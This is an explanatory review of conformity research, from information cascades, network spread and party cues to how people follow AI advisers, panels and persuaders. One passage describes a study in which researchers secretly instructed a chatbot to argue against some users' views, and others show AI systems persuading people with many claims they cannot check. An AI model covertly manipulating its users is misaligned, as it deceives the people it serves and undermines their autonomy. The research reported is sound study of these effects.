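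Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, because they had larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by accident. If this carries over to an industry with a handful of leading developers, knowing how cautious the companies are on average will not be enough to predict what they do together.

### When one contact is not enough

In Granovetter's model, each rioter can see everyone else in the crowd, but most people see only their own contacts, so the spread of a behaviour also depends on who knows whom. A single contact can pass on a disease or a piece of news, but people may need to see several contacts take a risky or costly step before they take it themselves. One acquaintance who takes it might be reckless or lucky, but that is less likely to be true of two. Acting alongside others also offers some protection if the step turns out badly.

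These two kinds of spread work best in different networks. In a clustered network, a person's contacts tend to know each other, so news keeps reaching people who have already heard it. In a random network, a person's contacts mostly don't know each other, so news reaches new people quickly. If hearing from one contact is enough, a behaviour should spread faster in the random network. If people need to hear from several contacts, the clustered network has the advantage, because two neighbours who adopt the behaviour probably share other neighbours, who can then hear from both.

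*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) compared how a behaviour spread through clustered and random networks. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and randomly assigned them to one of the two types of network, each with 98 to 144 people. Everyone had six "health buddies", or eight in the largest networks, whom they knew only by anonymous profiles. The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. One person started the spread in each network, and whenever somebody registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same.

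Over three weeks, an average of 53.77 per cent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26 per cent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. The University of Pennsylvania's *Spreading Behavior Online*, a page about the experiment, reports that registration reached more people and spread faster in the clustered network in all six pairs. People were significantly more likely to register after two buddies had registered than after only one had. A third buddy added a smaller increase. Further buddies made no significant difference, though few people had more than three buddies who registered.

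People were assigned to networks at random, so differences between them cannot easily explain the result. The reason the second message worked is less clear, since it could have served as a reminder as well as a second endorsement. If people want reinforcement before registering for a free forum, which carries little risk, they may want more before doing something dangerous, but the experiment did not test this.

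Hospital staff deciding on an AI tool may resemble Centola's participants, because they hear mainly from colleagues at a few other hospitals who also talk to each other. The leading AI developers can all watch one another, so the number of rivals that have acted matters more for them than the shape of the network.

### Popularity that everyone can see

A public ranking lets people follow the choices of thousands of strangers at once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market in which 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard of. Only some participants could see what earlier participants had chosen, and the researchers varied how strong this social influence was.

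Stronger social influence made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that separate copies of the market produced very different, weakly correlated rankings. This would not have been visible in a single chart, because whichever song came top would have looked like the obvious winner.

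In a simple model of how visible popularity can have this effect, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Early leads that arise by chance attract more downloads. After a thousand listeners, every possible split is equally likely, so 900 to 100 is as likely as 500 to 500. If the listeners instead chose by coin toss without seeing the counts, early leads would tend to average out, and each song would almost certainly get between 450 and 550 of the thousand downloads.

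In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) used a false ranking in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not come to match the false ranking.

The song experiments show that the most popular option may owe much of its lead to chance. The same may be true of an AI model that an operator picks because many others use it. But the experiments cannot show how often popularity leads people into a serious mistake, because people choosing free songs have little to lose and there is no correct answer to which song they should like.

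### What each model takes for granted

The cascade model assumes that people decide one at a time, in an order fixed in advance. If the first 25 hospitals all decided before seeing each other's choices, later ones could infer 25 trial results and would rarely go wrong. If hospitals could choose when to act, they would have a reason to wait and learn from whoever went first. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that the best-informed would tend to move first, since they gain least from waiting. That would produce a fragile cascade based on a single trial. Granovetter's riot model doesn't fix the order, but it still requires someone willing to act first.

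The models and experiments differ in what people can see. The hospitals see every earlier decision but none of the evidence. The rioters see how many have joined, Centola's participants heard only from their buddies, and some of the music listeners saw everyone's choices. AI developers can see some of their rivals' behaviour much more easily than the rest. A public statement, like those that heads of AI companies made in September 2026, reaches every rival, but rivals may not notice for months that a company has shortened a safety test. A company cannot respond to a change it has not noticed, so public gestures may spread through an industry more readily than private practices.

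The cascade model also gives everyone the same payoffs. If a children's hospital and a trauma centre need different things from an X-ray tool, one's decision is weaker evidence for the other. Granovetter's model lets payoffs vary from person to person and change with the number of people who have acted. In the cascade model, one person's choice doesn't affect what another gains, just as one listener's download doesn't change how a song sounds to the next.

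That last assumption fits hospitals fairly well but fits rival AI developers badly, because one company's release can take customers from another. If several companies shortened their safety tests one after another, it could therefore look like an information cascade even if none of them had learned anything from its rivals.

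## What changes when opinion is polarised?

In the cascade model, a hospital pays attention to every earlier decision, whoever made it, but people in rival political camps look mainly to their own side. A country split in half can therefore have two majorities to conform to. Contact with other people sometimes makes the camps disagree more and sometimes helps both of them get the facts right.

### Whose agreement counts

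A reference group is the group a person looks to for guidance on what someone like them should think. For a committed Democrat, this is mostly other Democrats, so a large majority of Republicans exerts little pressure to conform. Republican support for an idea may even put the Democrat off it.

This can be sensible when the question is about values. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new law fits her values. Her own party supports 80 per cent of the laws that fit her values and 20 per cent of those that don't. The other party supports 30 per cent of the laws that fit and 70 per cent of those that don't. If she hears that her own party supports the law, her estimate should rise to 80 per cent. If she then hears that the other party supports it too, her estimate should fall to about 63 per cent (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14)).

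The same reasoning rarely works for facts. When a question has two possible answers, an opponent's choice of one is evidence against it only if opponents are wrong more often than right. But people seem to distrust opponents even on non-political matters. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that participants turned to politically like-minded people for help with an unrelated task even when others were more accurate at it.

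### The party or the policy?

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how much a party's position matters compared with the policy itself. He gave students with strong political views an invented newspaper report about a welfare scheme. In one version the scheme was generous, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance. In the other it was harsh, paying $250 a month for at most a year and a half. The report also said either that 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans supported the scheme, or the reverse.

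The table shows average support among the 72 students whose answers Cohen analysed, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students and scheme | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous scheme | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, harsh scheme | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous scheme | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, harsh scheme | 3.00 | 4.86 |

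Liberals preferred a harsh scheme that Democrats supported to a generous one that Republicans supported, while conservatives preferred the generous one. Failure to notice the difference between the schemes doesn't explain this, because in a second experiment, liberals who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous scheme, by 4.75 to 3.31.

Like Asch's participants, the students underestimated how much others had influenced them. They rated the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their opinion, but rated the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25.

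Cohen explained these results by arguing that a party's position changes what people take a policy to be. The same job-training programme can look like a way of helping people to help themselves, or like a handout. Fear of standing out cannot easily explain the results. In a version with 29 liberals, participants sealed their anonymous answers in envelopes and dropped them in a box, and support for the generous scheme still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. Laziness is also an unlikely explanation, because conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading as carefully as those who didn't know them, and remembered about as many details.

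Cohen's samples were small and he chose students with strong views, so the effect is probably weaker in the general population. He also expected it to be weaker when a policy's merits are clear or its moral meaning is already settled, as with abortion. More recent work gives some support to the point about clarity. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, whereas encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. But Cohen's students followed their party despite having plenty of detail, so information does not always reduce reliance on party cues.

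### Talking to people who already agree

Cohen's students formed their opinions alone, but people also discuss politics, often with others on their own side. Like-minded groups tend to end a discussion with a more extreme view than their members held at the start, an effect called group polarisation. If six people rate a proposal 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, conformity alone would bring them all towards the average of 7. With group polarisation, the average itself moves, perhaps to 8.

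Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated this with secondary-school students in Paris in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). Groups of four students rated statements individually, discussed each one until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them individually again. The students began mildly favourable to President de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and the discussions strengthened both attitudes. The change persisted when they answered alone, which suggests that they had not just been going along with the group.

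In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought 63 citizens of Colorado together in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart. Because every group was like-minded, the experiment cannot show whether mixed groups would have moved closer together.

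One explanation for group polarisation is that members hear one-sided arguments. Suppose six people favour a law. Each knows two arguments for it that nobody else knows, and they all know the same argument against it. After they share their arguments, each person knows twelve for the law and only one against. They may reasonably feel more confident, unless they remember that the group wasn't a fair sample of opinion. A panel of AI agents that all argue for one side might affect a person in the same way.

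The other main explanation is social comparison. People often want to hold the view their group admires at least as firmly as their peers do. Someone who considers herself a strong supporter of a climate treaty may discover that she is only average in her group, and so take a more extreme position to remain a strong supporter by comparison. One-sided arguments are a form of informational influence, while social comparison is mainly normative. People in the Paris and Colorado discussions heard each other's arguments and positions together, so both kinds of influence could have affected them.

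### When other people's answers help

A different kind of contact between liberals and conservatives made people more accurate in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018). The participants were 2,400 Americans recruited online, half liberal and half conservative. Everyone saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice, forecast how much ice there would be in 2025, and could then revise their answer twice. Some did this alone, while others were in networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average answer of four others before revising. More accurate answers earned more money, up to $2.50.

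The University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Can social media networks reduce political polarization on climate change?* (2018), reports that nearly 40 per cent of Republicans and 26 per cent of Democrats at first wrongly thought the ice was increasing. After seeing other people's answers in networks without party labels, 88 per cent of Republicans and 86 per cent of Democrats got the direction right. Among people who revised their answers alone, conservatives improved by only about three percentage points and liberals by about five.

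Both camps started out right more often than wrong, so each could learn from the other. A conservative who moved towards the average of a mixed group usually moved towards the truth.

Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five conservative-only networks and five liberal-only networks to test whether mixing the two groups mattered. Liberals did about as well among themselves as in mixed networks. Among conservatives, 71.3 per cent gave the right direction by the end in conservative-only networks, compared with 88.3 per cent in mixed ones.

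A later experiment was more encouraging about people who hear only from their own side. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) describes how Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put Republicans and Democrats in separate groups and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. After participants saw other party members' answers, their beliefs became 35 per cent more accurate. The two parties' beliefs also moved closer together, although nobody had seen an answer from the other side.

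So contact across camps is not always necessary. The climate experiment suggests such contact can still help the camp that starts further from the truth, but five networks are too few to be sure.

### Why the results differ

The Colorado groups discussed what governments ought to do, while participants in the network experiments estimated quantities with a correct answer. The Colorado groups also argued face to face, whereas people in the climate networks saw only an average. An average contains no one-sided arguments and gives people little chance to show how committed they are. No single experiment has varied all these things, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

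Paying people for accuracy may also change their answers. In *Do you really believe that?*, an experiment on polarised topics, about 15 per cent of Republicans vehemently rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century. About 30 per cent of Democrats just as strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. Neither group of extreme answers appeared when participants earned money for accurate estimates. Some of these answers may therefore have expressed loyalty to a side more than belief. However, part of the change could have come from asking participants to estimate a number instead of rating a statement.

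Party labels are the best-known obstacle to learning from opponents. Some of the climate networks showed the Republican elephant and the Democratic donkey at the bottom of the screen. On average, conservatives' forecasts moved 0.56 million square kilometres closer to NASA's projection in networks with these logos, 0.57 million in networks without them, and 0.33 million among those who revised alone. Only the improvement without logos was reliably larger than the improvement alone, but the two network figures are almost identical. Centola therefore overstated the effect when he said in the university's summary that the improvements "vanished completely" with the logos. The logos seem to have done more to stop people correcting the direction of their forecasts than to stop them reducing the size of their errors.

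The shape of the network also matters. Everyone in the climate networks had the same number of contacts, so no one person's mistake could dominate. When a few people have far more influence than the rest, the group's accuracy depends on theirs. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether this centralisation helps or hurts depends on how people's first estimates are spread, so neither a centralised network nor an equal one is best for every question.

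Showing people more of the other side's choices could backfire. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* presents a mathematical model in which people are drawn to the choices of their own camp and repelled by those of the other. If the attraction is stronger than the repulsion and the camps are about equal in size, people end up agreeing when they see everyone equally often. But suppose each ally attracts a person twice as strongly as each opponent repels them. If opponents make up more than two-thirds of the people they see, the combined repulsion is stronger, and they will abandon a choice that everyone shares. This result assumes that opponents' choices repel people, which they did not do in the unlabelled climate networks.

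### Is opinion about AI polarised?

Americans across party lines are worried about AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent, though each poll worded the question differently. In one of the most recent, a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

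There is similar agreement on regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. An AI Policy Institute poll, described in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 68 per cent supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release.

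Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom they trust to regulate AI than over how much it concerns them. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported almost no difference in general concern, but Tech Brew (2025) highlighted the same research's figures on trust in regulators.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
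| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Government should review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Tech Brew |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | 54% | about 33% | Tech Brew |

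Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 percentage points on whether AI is developing too fast, but most people in both parties think it is. This isn't polarisation, if that means two camps on opposite sides with few people in between. The majorities in the two parties do take opposite sides on whether they trust regulators. That split may have more to do with who runs the government than with AI, since a Democrat can want strict rules and still doubt that a Republican administration will write good ones.

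In the Navigator Research survey, anxiety about AI varied more with how often people used it than with their party. Among Democrats, 46 per cent were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 34 per cent of Republicans, a gap of 12 points. The gap between people who rarely or never use AI (58 per cent) and frequent users (26 per cent) was 32 points. Using AI may reassure people, or anxious people may avoid it. Although frequent users were less anxious, 62 per cent of them still wanted more regulation.

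Some opinions are splitting along party lines, though. According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable. This is better evidence of a growing divide than a comparison of separate polls with different questions, but it doesn't demonstrate group polarisation, which would require measuring opinions before and after people talked to their own side.

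Cohen's experiments suggest that the divide could spread to the pace of AI if party leaders took clearly opposite positions, because their supporters might follow them. Few voters know the details of AI policy, and neither party has a settled reputation on it. In the September survey, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. President Trump publicly rejected calls for a slowdown in mid-September, yet about two weeks later 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Without a matching survey from before he spoke, it is impossible to tell whether his remarks changed anyone's mind.

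AI researchers seem to lean the same way as the public. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People inside the companies may not agree. Many AI researchers work elsewhere, and there seems to be no comparable public survey of the leading developers' staff.

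### Doubts that everyone keeps private

The silence of a company's staff is weak evidence that they approve of its pace. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately doubt a norm that they believe the others support. Each person goes along with it in public, and the others mistake this for real support. In Kelman's terms, they mostly comply with the norm without internalising it.

In a well-known 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton University students tended to think they were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than the average student was. This could not be true of nearly all of them, because they were the students being averaged. They had seen other people drinking and joking about it, but had not seen those people's doubts.

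Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Suppose 60 of its 100 safety testers think the company is releasing models too quickly, but each believes that only 20 colleagues agree. A tester who would speak up if they thought 50 colleagues agreed stays quiet, and that silence reinforces their colleagues' mistake. Similarly, a Republican voter who is worried about the speed of AI might conclude from Trump's remarks that most Republicans disagree, when just over half share the worry.

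Both cases are only possibilities without evidence of what people believe others think. A survey can gather that evidence by asking people anonymously for their own opinion and then how many colleagues or fellow party members they think share it. If the 60 worried testers guessed that only 20 were worried, publishing the true number might be enough to get them talking. If they guessed 60 and still kept quiet, they would have some other reason, such as fear for their jobs.

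## Do people conform to AI systems as they do to other people?

People who keep their doubts to themselves often fear what colleagues will think of them. An AI system can't shun anyone, so its users have less reason to hide a disagreement with it. They may still follow it because they think it knows better. In experiments, this informational influence seems to explain most of the conformity to AI systems, although some people also feel left out when several AI agents agree with one another. A single AI system can also change people's minds by argument. Its influence is most dangerous when its advice is wrong and hard to check, as it can be in medicine.

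### Six people or one machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Asch's experiment to compare pressure from people with pressure from AI systems. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants answered without outside influence. Others joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answer to each dilemma. Four confederates spoke before the participant and two afterwards. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates' answer went against what most people consider right.

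The remaining participants heard a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had recorded it in advance. For some, the voice gave only its answers, while for others it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

People conformed about as much to the voice that gave reasons as to the six confederates, and clearly less to the voice that gave only answers. This doesn't show that one machine is as influential as a crowd, because the confederates gave no reasons. The conformity score is also hard to interpret, because Venerina and colleagues say they measured distance from answers derived from the uninfluenced group, yet they count a small distance as conformity.

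After speaking, each participant also wrote an answer on a private form, which allows a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on that score. Spoken and written answers differed 56 per cent of the time among people who had faced the confederates, 2.6 per cent among those who heard the voice give reasons and 0.8 per cent among those who heard it give only answers.

In Kelman's terms, many people complied with the human group without accepting its view. The 0.8 per cent figure means little, because people who rarely followed the voice had few answers to take back. But people who followed the voice that gave reasons wrote down the same answers they had given aloud, so they had probably changed their minds. One participant who heard only bare answers explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

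### Panels that agree and panels that split

A single voice can't form a majority, but people can now put the same question to several AI models at once. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied the effect of such panels on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one of these kinds:

- whether someone in the United States in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year;
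- whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years;
- whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

Participants read a short profile, made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent). GPT-4o, a language model, put the reasons for their predictions into words. Before seeing any advice, participants were right in about 64 per cent of cases, so each adviser was only slightly more accurate than they were.

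Panels of three advisers helped more than a single adviser on two of the tasks. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one. Median accuracy in the dating task was 68 per cent with three and 64 per cent with one. The number of advisers did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

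Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel.

| Task and response | Unanimous panel | One adviser dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Income: switched to the panel's answer | 84% | 44% |
| Income: kept their own correct answer when the panel was wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Income: switched when the panel was right | 90% | 46% |
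| Reoffending: switched to the panel's answer | 56% | 28% |
| Reoffending: kept their own correct answer when the panel was wrong | 42% | 75% |
| Reoffending: switched when the panel was right | 54% | 31% |
| Dating: switched to the panel's answer | 63% | 35% |
| Dating: kept their own correct answer when the panel was wrong | 32% | 65% |
| Dating: switched when the panel was right | 59% | 37% |

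Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong and one's own answer was right. In the income task, people did this about four times in five when a unanimous panel was wrong. A single dissenting adviser made them much more likely to keep a correct answer. An ally had a similar effect on Asch's participants.

However, dissent also made people reject good advice. The two effects largely cancelled out, so people were not noticeably better at telling when the panel was wrong. In the income task, when people initially disagreed with the panel, they ended up right 57 per cent of the time if it was unanimous and 51 per cent if it was split. The gaps in the other tasks were similar in size and not statistically significant.

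Trusting a unanimous panel more than a split one can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a unanimous panel is right about 93 per cent of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). When the panel splits, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Someone who switches more readily to a unanimous panel's answer may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly, provided the advisers' mistakes are independent.

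Tsuchiya and Baba also relied on dissent that arose when the models happened to disagree, rather than planting it as Asch did. The models may have disagreed more often on unusual or ambiguous profiles, so some of the difference between the two columns could come from the cases themselves.

With five advisers, two dissenters reduced switching more than one did. In the reoffending task, people switched in 67 per cent of cases when the panel was unanimous, 38 per cent when one adviser dissented and 21 per cent when two did. In the income task, the figures were 88, 74 and 30 per cent, though the drop with one dissenter was not significant. Advice from panels that split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, which may be why five advisers were no better than one.

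### Higher stakes, less switching

People resisted the panels more in the reoffending task than in the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba had reminded them that such predictions have serious consequences in real courts. This result seems to conflict with the eyewitness experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which higher stakes made people copy others more when the task was hard.

The two results may not conflict, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not run a low-stakes version of the same task. Participants may have resisted because they thought they knew something about crime, or because they disliked letting a machine judge a defendant. One wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". This concern does not apply to the eyewitness experiment, where the participant and the confederates were all human witnesses. None of the experiments described here varied the stakes of a single hard task while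 AI systems, rather than people, supplied the wrong answers.

### Can a group of machines make someone feel left out?

Two results from Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people don't follow AI panels to win approval. If they did, making the advisers seem more human should strengthen the effect. In a test with 88 of their participants, giving three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to how often people switched or how accurate they were. Participants who saw the ordinary panels also reported little pressure, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

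Tsuchiya and Baba still concluded that both kinds of influence affected participants. People who felt more pressure switched more often in one of the main study's nine groups, and people who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched more often in two. Chance alone would produce about one such correlation in 18 comparisons, so these three are weak evidence for either kind of influence. Participants' comments included examples of both. One followed the advisers because "the majority seemed more correct", while another found that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring".

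An earlier experiment found stronger signs of normative influence. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, asked just over 90 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Groups of every size gave the same set of arguments.

When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' side on a six-point scale. People who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from the agent's side. Five agents did not have a significantly larger effect than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed so hard that some people resisted to protect their freedom to choose.

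People who already agreed with the agents showed something like group polarisation. Their opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents and 0.13 points with three. Extra arguments cannot explain this difference, because everyone heard the same ones. But people who talked to one agent moved by 0.25 points, which was not significantly different from either figure, so the experiment does not establish that a group of agreeing agents polarises people more than a single agent does.

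Participants who talked to a group of AI agents reported more pressure to agree than those who talked to one, but did not report relying more on the agents for information. One person who talked to a single agent described feeling pressure, compared with four who talked to three agents and six who talked to five. One of them compared the group to a high-school clique.

People in this experiment discussed matters of opinion, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba asked for predictions that would turn out right or wrong. When a question has no correct answer, agreement is weaker evidence, so social pressure can play a larger part. Users may also assume that several agents on one website are the same system repeating itself. A host agent pointed out that the others all agreed, which may have added to the pressure. Each group had only about 30 people. The agents mostly recited scripted arguments, and newer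 systems that can respond to what a person says might have a different effect.

### An AI that appears to change its mind

An AI agent can also act as a fellow listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. A second agent called Yuu joined most of them and began by raising doubts. In some conversations Yuu announced on its third turn that it now agreed, while in others it stayed sceptical.

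People's own acceptance jumped when Yuu was persuaded. By the end, those who had chatted with Yuu and then seen it persuaded had changed their attitude by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those who had chatted with a Yuu that never agreed. Seeing Yuu persuaded had significantly less effect on attitudes without the friendly chat beforehand. This suggests that people were responding partly to their brief relationship with Yuu.

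But the paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. Attitudes did not change significantly more with a persuaded Yuu than with no second agent. A sceptical Yuu reduced the change by 0.36 points compared with no second agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a doubting AI companion helps people resist persuasion than that a compliant one makes them give in.

### Argument without a crowd

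Conformity means responding to the fact that others hold a view, rather than to their reasons for it. Participants in Venerina and colleagues' study were much more willing to follow a machine once it gave reasons, which suggests that much of AI's influence may come from persuasion by argument rather than conformity.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strong that influence can be. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In one experiment, the persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's opinions on British policy questions 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did.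 The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

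The number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. They may have been trying to learn the truth, but informational influence does not protect people from wrong information.

AI systems also persuaded people to donate more money. In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

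Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

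Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. But even people who encountered the argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. The covert passages that mentioned basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

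The comparison also favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, whereas the covert remarks might have come weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show how much persuasion can fade. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole sample, but still less than a third of the open one.

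The participants had come to trust the chatbot slightly more during the first month, but its passing hints had little effect on them. This suggests that people don't simply conform to a familiar assistant. People who received the hints were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might have more influence, but they would be more likely to notice.

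### Wrong advice in medical decisions

Chatbot users may not care much about basic income, but doctors have strong reasons to want the right diagnosis. Doctors also face hard questions, and Baron and colleagues' results suggest that people rely most on others when a question is hard and getting it right matters to them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists normally rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 20 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

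More experienced radiologists did better, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Like Asch's participants looking at lines, the radiologists could see the images for themselves, but a mammogram is much harder to judge. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI systems more when the answer is harder to check independently, and that junior doctors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice. This suggests informational influence, since someone who only wanted to please the machine would have no reason to follow it more on difficult cases.

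People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT while working through six fictitious cases, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one of the two groups, and physicians in that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

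The most detailed evidence on when doctors defer to AI comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. After giving a first answer, they saw an AI system's answer with links to medical sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then revise their own.

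The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time.

How well physicians resisted the AI's wrong answers depended heavily on the sources. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Apparent support also raised the rate at which they accepted correct advice from 34 to 77 per cent.

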